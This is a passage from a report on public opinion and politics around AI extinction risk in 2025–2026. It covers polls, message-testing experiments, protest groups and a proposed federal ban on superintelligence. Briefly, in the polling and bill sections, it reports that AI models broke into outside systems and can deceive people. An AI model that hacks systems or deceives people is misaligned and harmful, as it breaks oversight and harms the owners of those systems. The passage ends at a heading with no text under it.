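Polls that campaigners pay for need more caution, but the sponsor is not the only reason their results can differ from those of other polls. The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025, around the time of its statement. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. Quinnipiac's figure for a similar-sounding position was 30%, but its question was about "powerful AI systems", which could include products people already use. The institute asked about superhuman AI, which does not exist yet. Its 64% also combines people who would wait with people who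 would never build it.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a December 2025 survey in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option is easy to agree with, and it doesn't commit anyone to a pause, so people who disagree about pausing, such as Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, could both choose it.

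In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov tested how much a question's wording affects the answers. It split people at random into three groups and asked each a differently worded question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The pause letter's warning | 61% | 19% |
| The warning and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

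The arguments made almost no difference. The September 2026 polls differ from one another by far more, mainly because they offered different choices. When reading a poll about a pause, it therefore helps to look first at the possible answers.

### Whether September changed minds

Support for slowing AI down dates back to at least July 2023, when YouGov polled 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

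The best test of whether the September alarm changed public opinion is a question that the same pollster asked before and after it. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, and it describes these results as little changed from March. But the question is about daily life, and a person might become much more afraid of extinction without expecting their own day to change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, found that some kinds of worry were growing.

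Over a longer period, most of the change in public mood came in 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. It had risen to 52% by the following summer and was 52% again in June 2026. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, by contrast, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Gallup lets people answer that harm and good are about equal, and more than half do, so its 31% is not comparable with Quinnipiac's 53%.

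### Other countries

Politico asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points per country. Support for a pause was 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. A gap of less than about three points between two countries could be due to chance, so support is probably higher in Britain than in Germany, but the other countries are hard to rank. Spain had the largest share in favour of continuing, at 39.8%.

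Americans stand out more for fatalism about AI than for wanting a pause. In the US, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The average across all six countries was 12%, which implies an average of about 11% for the other five.

Majorities in several of the countries polled said they would accept their own country falling behind in AI if that meant developing it more safely. Nearly half of Trump's voters said instead that the United States should not give up its lead, even if keeping it meant taking risks. These attitudes affect whether rivals could agree to slow down, but the poll did not include China, where they would matter most.

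In an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, 37% of British adults would pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards are in place, and a further 18% would stop developing them altogether. Similarly, 30% of Americans told Quinnipiac that companies should stop until someone can evaluate safety. These two questions come closest to the demand to prohibit development until it is safe, and a large minority was in favour in both polls.

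Almost one in four people Opinium polled said the recent warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. The company's figures are self-reported, and people are poor at recalling how often they use an app, so records of actual use would be better evidence.

### Party, age and sex

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) shows that this has reversed.

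| More concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

The two ends of the political spectrum account for most of the change since 2023. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it changed little among moderates in both parties. Pew did this survey in June 2026, so the reversal came before Coxon's thread and before Trump told reporters he had no concerns about extinction. It followed Trump's return to office and his administration's embrace of the AI industry, which may have led people on both sides to take their cue from him.

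The gap between the parties in September varied with the question. Data for Progress found 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans in favour of the bill, a gap of nine points, even though two progressives had proposed it. In Politico's poll, 58% of people who voted for the Democratic candidate in 2024 wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters, a gap of 14 points. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives AP-NORC's figures as 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, a gap of 22 points. In the *Economist* poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. Later polls found wider gaps, except that the *Economist* poll came just before AP-NORC's. The issue may have become more partisan during the month, but each poll asked something different, so the wording could also explain the trend.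 The most extreme answer in Politico's poll, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, was chosen by 17% on each side.

Young adults worry more about AI than older adults do. In the second YouGov poll of April 2023, 60% of people under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those 65 and over. Young people were also more worried about asteroids, aliens and climate change, though not about nuclear weapons, so part of the gap reflects a gloomier view of the future. The age gap was smaller in September 2026, when 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those 60 and older told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports that the share of under-30s who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

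Women are warier of AI than men, but they do not seem to fear extinction from it more. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 27% of women and 19% of men said advances in AI made them feel scared, while 13% of women and 20% of men felt excited. When YouGov asked in 2025 about the most likely causes of human extinction, 17% of women and 16% of men included AI.

### What a reader poll cannot tell

People who use AI more, or say they know a lot about it, are more worried about it. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI had this concern, compared with 36% overall. Age explains some of this, because young people use AI more.

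This is one reason to ignore polls that websites run among their own readers, such as the one on AI by the popular-science site Live Science. Its readers are probably more interested in technology than most people, and their views would differ from the public's even if they all answered.

Most readers do not answer, however, and those who do are likely to feel strongly. Suppose that only 20% of a site's readers want to halt AI. If 10% of those readers vote but only 2% of the others do, supporters of a halt cast 20 of every 36 votes, or 56%. The site would report a majority for a view that 80% of its readers reject. Collecting more votes would not help, because readers who want a halt would still be more likely to vote.

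YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, but the company chooses whom to invite so that the sample resembles the population in age, race, education and other ways. It then weights the answers to correct any remaining imbalance. Neither step can remove differences nobody has measured, such as how much people like filling in surveys. Fox News instead drew names at random from a national list of voters, although many people contacted this way refuse to take part.

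### What people expect AI to be able to do

Much of the specialists' alarm rests on short timelines, but the public seems to have become alarmed without them. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence" (Android Central, 2025). Most respondents also thought that AI would destroy humanity one day, so at least one in ten must have given both answers. The two can be consistent, since a technology could kill people without being more intelligent than they are, but the usual argument for extinction depends on AI surpassing human intelligence.

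A majority also agrees with the opposite statement. In spring 2026 YouGov asked how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. About 10% said it already was, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely, and 27% thought it unlikely. Opinion may have changed in the five months between the polls, especially after that winter's progress. But it is just as plausible that many people have no settled view and tend to call whatever a pollster describes "somewhat likely".

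Neither question included a date, but the same spring survey came closer to asking for a timeline by having people compare AI with professionals now and in ten years. The table shows the share who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better.

| Task | Better than professionals now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
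| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

People expected little to change by 2036. Only 28% thought AI would be better than professional scientists at research by then, whereas Patel now expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. These answers came before AI proved famous theorems in the autumn, and a new survey might get different ones. But 45% in the same poll were concerned that AI would end the human race, so many of them must have been imagining something other than a machine that outdoes every scientist. Respondents seemed more worried about other harms, with 63% very concerned about fake video and audio, 57% about losing human oversight of decisions and 45% about jobs, but only 18% about the end of humanity.

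Quinnipiac found a similar pattern in September, when 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A politician responding to the public's fears would probably address fraud, jobs and weapons first, and the control of a superintelligence later, if at all.

### How much it matters to voters

A person can hold an alarming opinion about AI but rarely think about it. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the issues that matter most to them, so respondents have to weigh AI against prices, health care and other issues.

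In the *Argument* poll, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore named AI as a top issue, barely more than the 6% of all voters who did.

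Some of those voters may expect extinction in the distant future, since the question gave no date. Others may think nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving lorries, mentioned the film *Terminator* in an interview with the Associated Press and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." It is also possible that people chose "likely" without much conviction, as they might agree that a horror film was plausible.

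Polls on the importance of AI are misleading when respondents don't have to weigh it against other issues. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. They could call every goal very important, whereas respondents to the *Argument* poll had to choose two issues. Both results are accurate, but the *Argument* poll is a better guide to what people will vote on.

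The 6% figure comes from three months before Coxon's thread, and a month of alarming news would be most likely to raise salience. Jain thinks it could rise very suddenly. He compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. On this view, people's stated fears about AI are a better guide to how they might react if something terrible happened than to what they want from politicians before then.

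Voters who do care about AI may also not know whom to support. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% said the Democrats would do a better job on it, while 21% said the Republicans would and 39% trusted neither party.

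## Whether talk of extinction persuades people

Few of the voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct call it a top issue. Campaigners therefore have to convince people that the danger is real and then get them to act. In experiments, warnings of extinction have had modest success at convincing people, especially those new to the subject. They have done worse at getting people to act, and came last in two tests, one American and one British, that compared them with warnings about other harms.

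### Changing people's estimates

In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections, and then took questions. Audience members estimated the risk before and after the event. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people, about half of those present. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

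| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row means little because only two experts changed their answers, but the pattern in the other rows is more reliable. All the groups started with similar estimates, so having more room to move does not explain why the newcomers' estimates changed more.

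But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study themselves. People answered the second survey right after the event, when some may have felt they ought to agree, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

Opinions move much less when people have not chosen to hear the argument. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a "small and scrappy" poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each person gave a p(doom) before and after reading one of 11 short arguments. In the main round, with about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

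Even that small rise may not be due to the arguments. One of the 11 arguments was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and two of the real arguments raised estimates less than the decoy did. The least effective was the argument that experts take the danger seriously, which campaigners often use. A commenter plausibly suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while the median respondent had started at 11%.

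In an early round, the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 then lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. Soares's audience heard objections too, but he was there to answer them. The effect of counterarguments matters outside the laboratory because Jensen Huang or someone like him will soon dispute any public warning about extinction.

### From worry to policy

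*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna randomly assigned participants to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could be catastrophic, through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

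| What people were asked | Which article had the most effect |
|---|---|
| How high the existential risk is | Fear, followed by the mixed article |
| Whether a federal agency should regulate AI | All three raised support. Hope raised it most, but the gap between articles could be chance |
| Whether to pause some AI development for six months | Fear |
| Whether they would read and talk more about the risks | Fear and hope, both slightly |

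The frightening article raised the share of people who called the existential risk extremely high from 2% to 9%, but readers also found it less credible. Support for regulation depended partly on whether people thought it would work, and the hopeful article gave them more reason to think it would. Campaigners who want a pause might therefore do best with a different article from those who want a regulator.

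Johanna tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and so asks readers to treat the results with caution. There was only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Participants also reported their own emotions, and someone who already favoured a pause may have been more likely to feel afraid.

A larger experiment, published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025, tested a warning that was mostly about everyday harms. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on its benefits or its risks. The negative article covered harms such as surveillance, mistakes, and students who no longer learn to write. On seven-point scales, it lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points,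 but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21. The effect on support for regulation may have been smaller because many people already wanted it.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so its impatient members stayed in the sample. The results therefore describe people who actually read the text, which most people who come across a warning online probably don't do.

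Shorter warnings seem to have less effect. In an experiment by Bingaman and Brewer (2021), one group read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". In that group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence.

People do not need to hear about extinction to want AI regulation. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, found that negative messages about AI's effect on the environment also increased support for regulation. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

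### Which warnings make people want to act

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, with three on each theme. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

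Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also scored well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and were worst or second worst in most demographic groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth of the six themes.

The method can rank messages, but it cannot measure how much any of them would lead people to act. Someone who was moved by all 18 still had to pick a least compelling one each time. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and a single message can skew a theme's result. In the same test, one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

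People may also be poor judges of what would move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with the campaign group Extinction Rebellion UK that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users. The messages that moved people were different from those people said would move them.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, planned to measure real actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who are concerned about AI and the few who do anything. In March 2026 it published the results of the preregistered trial, which randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act.

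| Harm | Score on the index of willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index seems to be relative to the strongest message, because the top score is exactly 100, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation at the end of the survey, but that figure combines everyone in the trial, whatever they had read, and signing takes only a few seconds.

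The two tests gave similar results on extinction but different results on which message works best. The American test had no environmental theme, and the British one did not test harm to children, so each left out one of the other's strongest messages. Messages about jobs came first in America but well behind the environment in Britain. Focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest one reason worry about jobs might not lead to action. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs, but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and did not connect job loss with politics.

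### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die become anxious and defend themselves by dismissing the message or holding more firmly to what they already believe. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention and then put them off.

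The second is that people have poor intuitions about exponential growth. For example, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about one hour to as much as 27 in 20 months. Someone who expected it to grow by the same number of hours over the next 20 months would predict 53 hours, while someone who expected it to grow by the same factor would predict 729. This is why the researchers doubted that *AI 2027* had convinced many readers.

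The third is that people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives. Most people know AI takeover only from films, but any parent can imagine losing a child who had confided in a chatbot.

The researchers say they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI, and their own results fit the first one poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also reminders of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. The news stories that the researchers think moved the public most were about suicides. They also discuss another awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and helped to mobilise people. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it relies on the third explanation and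 leaves little for the first to explain.

A simpler explanation is that many people do not believe the warning. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely has good reason to choose a message about jobs instead, even if they are not defending themselves against the thought of death. The lower credibility of Johanna's frightening article fits this explanation. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that the 2023 statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war may itself put people off, but acknowledges that the data do not establish this.

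In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also readier to act on harms that were happening now, and on harms to others they felt responsible for. People can easily get angry with a company that builds a noisy data centre next door, but they may have nobody to be angry with when they hear that a future machine could kill everyone.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

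A message can convince people and still come last when compared with others. Suppose that reading about extinction makes 2% of people willing to write to their representative and reading about jobs makes 6% willing. A before-and-after study of the extinction message would show a real effect, while a test comparing the two messages would show that the extinction message did much worse. The Harvard study resembles the before-and-after study, and the Seismic Foundation's test is a comparison between messages.

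The studies also measured different things, and success on one measure may not carry over to another. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes an experiment, published in *Science Advances*, that tested 11 approaches against four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share information, and effort, measured by having people proofread rows of numbers to earn donations. Making people feel negative emotions increased sharing the most, but none of the approaches increased effort.

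Another difference is the audience. The University of Michigan's *Negative sentiment in environmental advocacy emails boosts engagement* (2024) reports that gloomier emails from environmental groups got more response, but only people who had already joined a mailing list received them. Warnings of extinction might likewise motivate existing supporters but not the general public. The Harvard results complicate this, since people who already knew the argument well changed their beliefs least. But Kestin and Soares measured beliefs, and a supporter whose estimate stayed at 70% could still have donated afterward.

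People's exposure to the message also varied, from one sentence to an hour with a book's author. Longer encounters had larger effects, but their audiences were also more willing, so these studies cannot show how much of the larger effect was due to the extra time.

### Whether September 2026 changes the answer

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that a popular movement built specifically around catastrophic risk would probably be hard to create and might even backfire. Ten months later, Coxon's thread about extinction drew a huge audience, and many people went looking for more information about the subject. This is evidence against the strongest form of Trippenbach and colleagues' first explanation, that most people turn away from the subject.

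This is much weaker evidence about mobilisation, because every participant in a message test reads the text, whereas in public life a message also has to spread. If the British index were proportional to the number of people who act, a warning about extinction would need about seven times as many readers as one about the environment to get as many people to act. Coxon's thread might well have had that many more readers. A message can therefore do badly in every experiment and still bring more people into a movement than its rivals. In the climate results, people most wanted to share frightening material, which suggests how this could happen.

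Coxon warned of extinction, but he also blamed two named companies and gave a date. That gave readers someone to be angry with and a danger close at hand, both of which were associated with action in the British trial. The messages that failed in October 2025 may have lacked them. Perhaps warnings of extinction mobilise people when they include a culprit and a date, which would reconcile the experiments with what happened in September. Researchers could test this by giving people the same warning with and without an accusation.

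The break-ins that summer are another possible cause. Public First, which conducted Politico's September poll, has suggested that public alarm could rise very rapidly as AI's abilities and dangers become more concrete. Some people may have been responding to the break-ins and used Coxon's thread only as an occasion to talk about AI.

A change in how much voters care about AI would be better evidence of persuasion than attention is. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) found in March that AI ranked only 30th of 40 issues in importance to Americans, but was rising faster than any other. A higher rank in the autumn could therefore just continue a trend that began before the thread. To credit the warning, one would need to see the rise speed up in September, ideally most of all among people who had heard about extinction rather than data centres.

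Trippenbach and colleagues recommend looking at donations and membership, for which campaign groups have dated records. The claim that the message cannot mobilise people would be hard to maintain if groups that talk mainly about extinction gained many members in September and most were still active the following spring. It would still be tenable if the new members soon left or had mostly belonged to similar groups before. The groups could also ask people why they joined, although the Facebook experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on the answers.

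The most direct test would be a field experiment like Extinction Rebellion's. Campaigners would show advertisements about extinction in some randomly chosen towns and advertisements about jobs or children in others, then count the messages that legislators received from each. The experiment would have to be large because few people respond to any advertisement. If 1 in 1,000 people wrote to a legislator after the weaker advertisement and 1.3 in 1,000 after the stronger one, researchers would need about 200,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if they randomised whole towns rather than individuals.

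## What protesters, voters and governments did

Groups campaigning to stop superintelligence are still small. Far more people have turned out against data centres, mostly for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. By December 2026, Congress had held votes, hearings and forums on AI but had not limited how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

### Marches, blockades and briefings

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. Its volunteers write to politicians and hold lawful demonstrations. About 60 people came to one outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and a few hundred joined a march through the King's Cross technology district in February 2026.

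StopAI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices until police arrested them. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a public talk by Altman to serve him with a subpoena for the protesters' trial.

Staff at ControlAI, a London non-profit, brief legislators one at a time. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians, about 7% of the two houses, had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Raus (2026) mentions in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that the group also supported a proposal by the MP Alex Sobel for a ban similar to the one Sanders wants.

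The Future of Life Institute held the broadest gathering, a one-day "Pro-Human Assembly", in Washington on 15 September, a week after Coxon's thread. Sanders, a socialist, and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, were on the programme. WKNO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) also lists religious leaders, two Hollywood actors and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among the scheduled speakers.

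They had no common plan against their shared opponent. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* describes loud applause for Casar, who promised to ban systems too powerful for humans to control. Representative Lori Trahan, another Democrat, asked instead for "a long sequence of small correct decisions" and promoted a modest bill she had written with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Sanders also used his speech to call for a public fund to share out the wealth of AI companies, a cause that does not unite left and right.

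### Threats and an attack

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after hearing that a man linked to StopAI might want to hurt them. StopAI said that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that the group had alerted the police and the AI companies. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's San Francisco home, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. Prosecutors said that after the attack he had threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, and that he had written about the danger AI posed to humanity. PauseAI confirmed that he had posted on its public chat server, said he had no role in the organisation, and condemned the attack.

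Some people in the industry blamed campaigners for the attack, arguing that if enough people are told a company is about to kill their children, somebody will act on it. Critics also point to Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which mentioned bombing data centres, though he was describing how states might enforce a treaty. Campaigners reply that a warning can be true even if a violent person believes it, and that legal protest gives frightened people an alternative to violence. Both sides have a point, since very few of the tens of millions of people who have seen these warnings have turned violent, but one person is enough to carry out an attack. The attack made no sense as a way to prevent extinction, because several companies are building the same technology and none of them depends on one man.

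### Data centres

Residents who fight a data centre usually want to avoid higher electricity bills, noise, or the loss of land and water. Several Democrats who won in the November 2025 elections had called on companies to pay for more of their own energy, according to Weigel (2025) in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Weigel found that candidates who started with household costs soon discovered a wider dislike of AI.

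Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to join the two causes. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a moratorium on new AI data centres. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented the pause as a way "to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill's findings, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quote Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon" and Amodei's forecast that it could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

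The alliance between data centres' neighbours and people worried about extinction could easily break up. Trump said in September that AI companies had agreed to give more money to schools near data centres and to help with energy costs. Neighbours worried about bills might accept that, but people worried about extinction would gain nothing, and would be worse off if the payments got a data centre approved. They also gain nothing when a company gives up on one town and builds in another. Local opposition helps them only if it spreads enough to make computing power scarce.

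### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, before Coxon resigned, and released the text on 23 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office justified the bill by citing the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems.

The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. This makes it stricter than the October 2025 statement, which sets conditions for ending its prohibition. The bill would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. A person who broke the law could go to prison for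 up to 20 years, and a company could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

How much this would prohibit depends on the definitions. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counted any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching humans is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that company president Greg Brockman said might qualify as AGI. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher bar for performance, counting systems that exceed humans across most domains. It also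 counts systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

The bill would also ban a second, much broader category of systems: those with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six traits it lists include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also cites a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

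Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the ban would outlaw the leading companies' existing models. The evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits the ban lists. The ban would cover possessing or funding such a system as well as building it, and the criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations. Read literally, the ban might cover someone who keeps a capable model on a home computer, since almost any chatbot can deceive a person if asked to.

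Casar replied to worries of this kind that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The new department could also supervise the removal of a dangerous ability, so a company might be able to keep the rest of the model. Some abilities would be easier to remove than others. A developer can leave virology papers out of the training data, but nobody knows how to remove the ability to deceive from a system that understands what people believe. The sponsors would accept *Reason*'s description to some extent, because the bill is meant to halt AI that can do AI research, including the newest models if they can already do it. The objection is much stronger against the bill's wording. A court would have to decide what "could lead to" superintelligence before sending someone to prison, and researchers disagree about that.

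Some people who share the sponsors' worries also oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but rejects a permanent ban that binds only the United States. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban. Several employees of AI companies, however, supported the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

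ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called a ban a "profound mistake" that would cost Americans medical advances and lower prices. Raus would rather enforce existing laws against hacking and fraud, and thinks a ban would leave America defenceless while Chinese companies carried on. Casar counters, in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), that Chinese models learn from American ones, so American limits and export controls would slow both countries while diplomats negotiated. Sanders pointed to the arms treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in the 1980s. But those two governments had spent years learning to count each other's missiles, and research methods are harder to track.

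The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Casar seems to be preparing a narrower one. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna had announced a similar plan in late September to ban self-improving AI until the government had safeguards in place. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, Khanna would also put independent auditors inside every frontier company, as Amodei has suggested, but have them report to a new federal agency.

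### Why Trump refused

Trump's main reason for not restricting AI is competition with China. He has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that the United States is far ahead. When reporters asked on 29 September about cooperating with Beijing, he answered, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" He also values the growth from AI investment, which has lifted the economy and the stock market. He told the United Nations that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He called international rules a "globalist scheme", and he trusts the companies to behave because an accident could ruin them.

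The first reason can also be used to argue for delay, as Amodei does, because a country that leads "by a lot" has time for some. The companies' self-interest was just as strong before the summer, and it didn't stop their models from breaking into other people's computers.

Trump told the UN, "We will only encourage superintelligence." The statement was probably less extreme than it sounds. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that he seemed unaware of the word's technical meaning. He was using it as a new name for the whole field because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake, and a week later he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He was promising to encourage AI in general, though he has shown no sign of wanting to exclude the kind that worries Yudkowsky.

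### The White House accord

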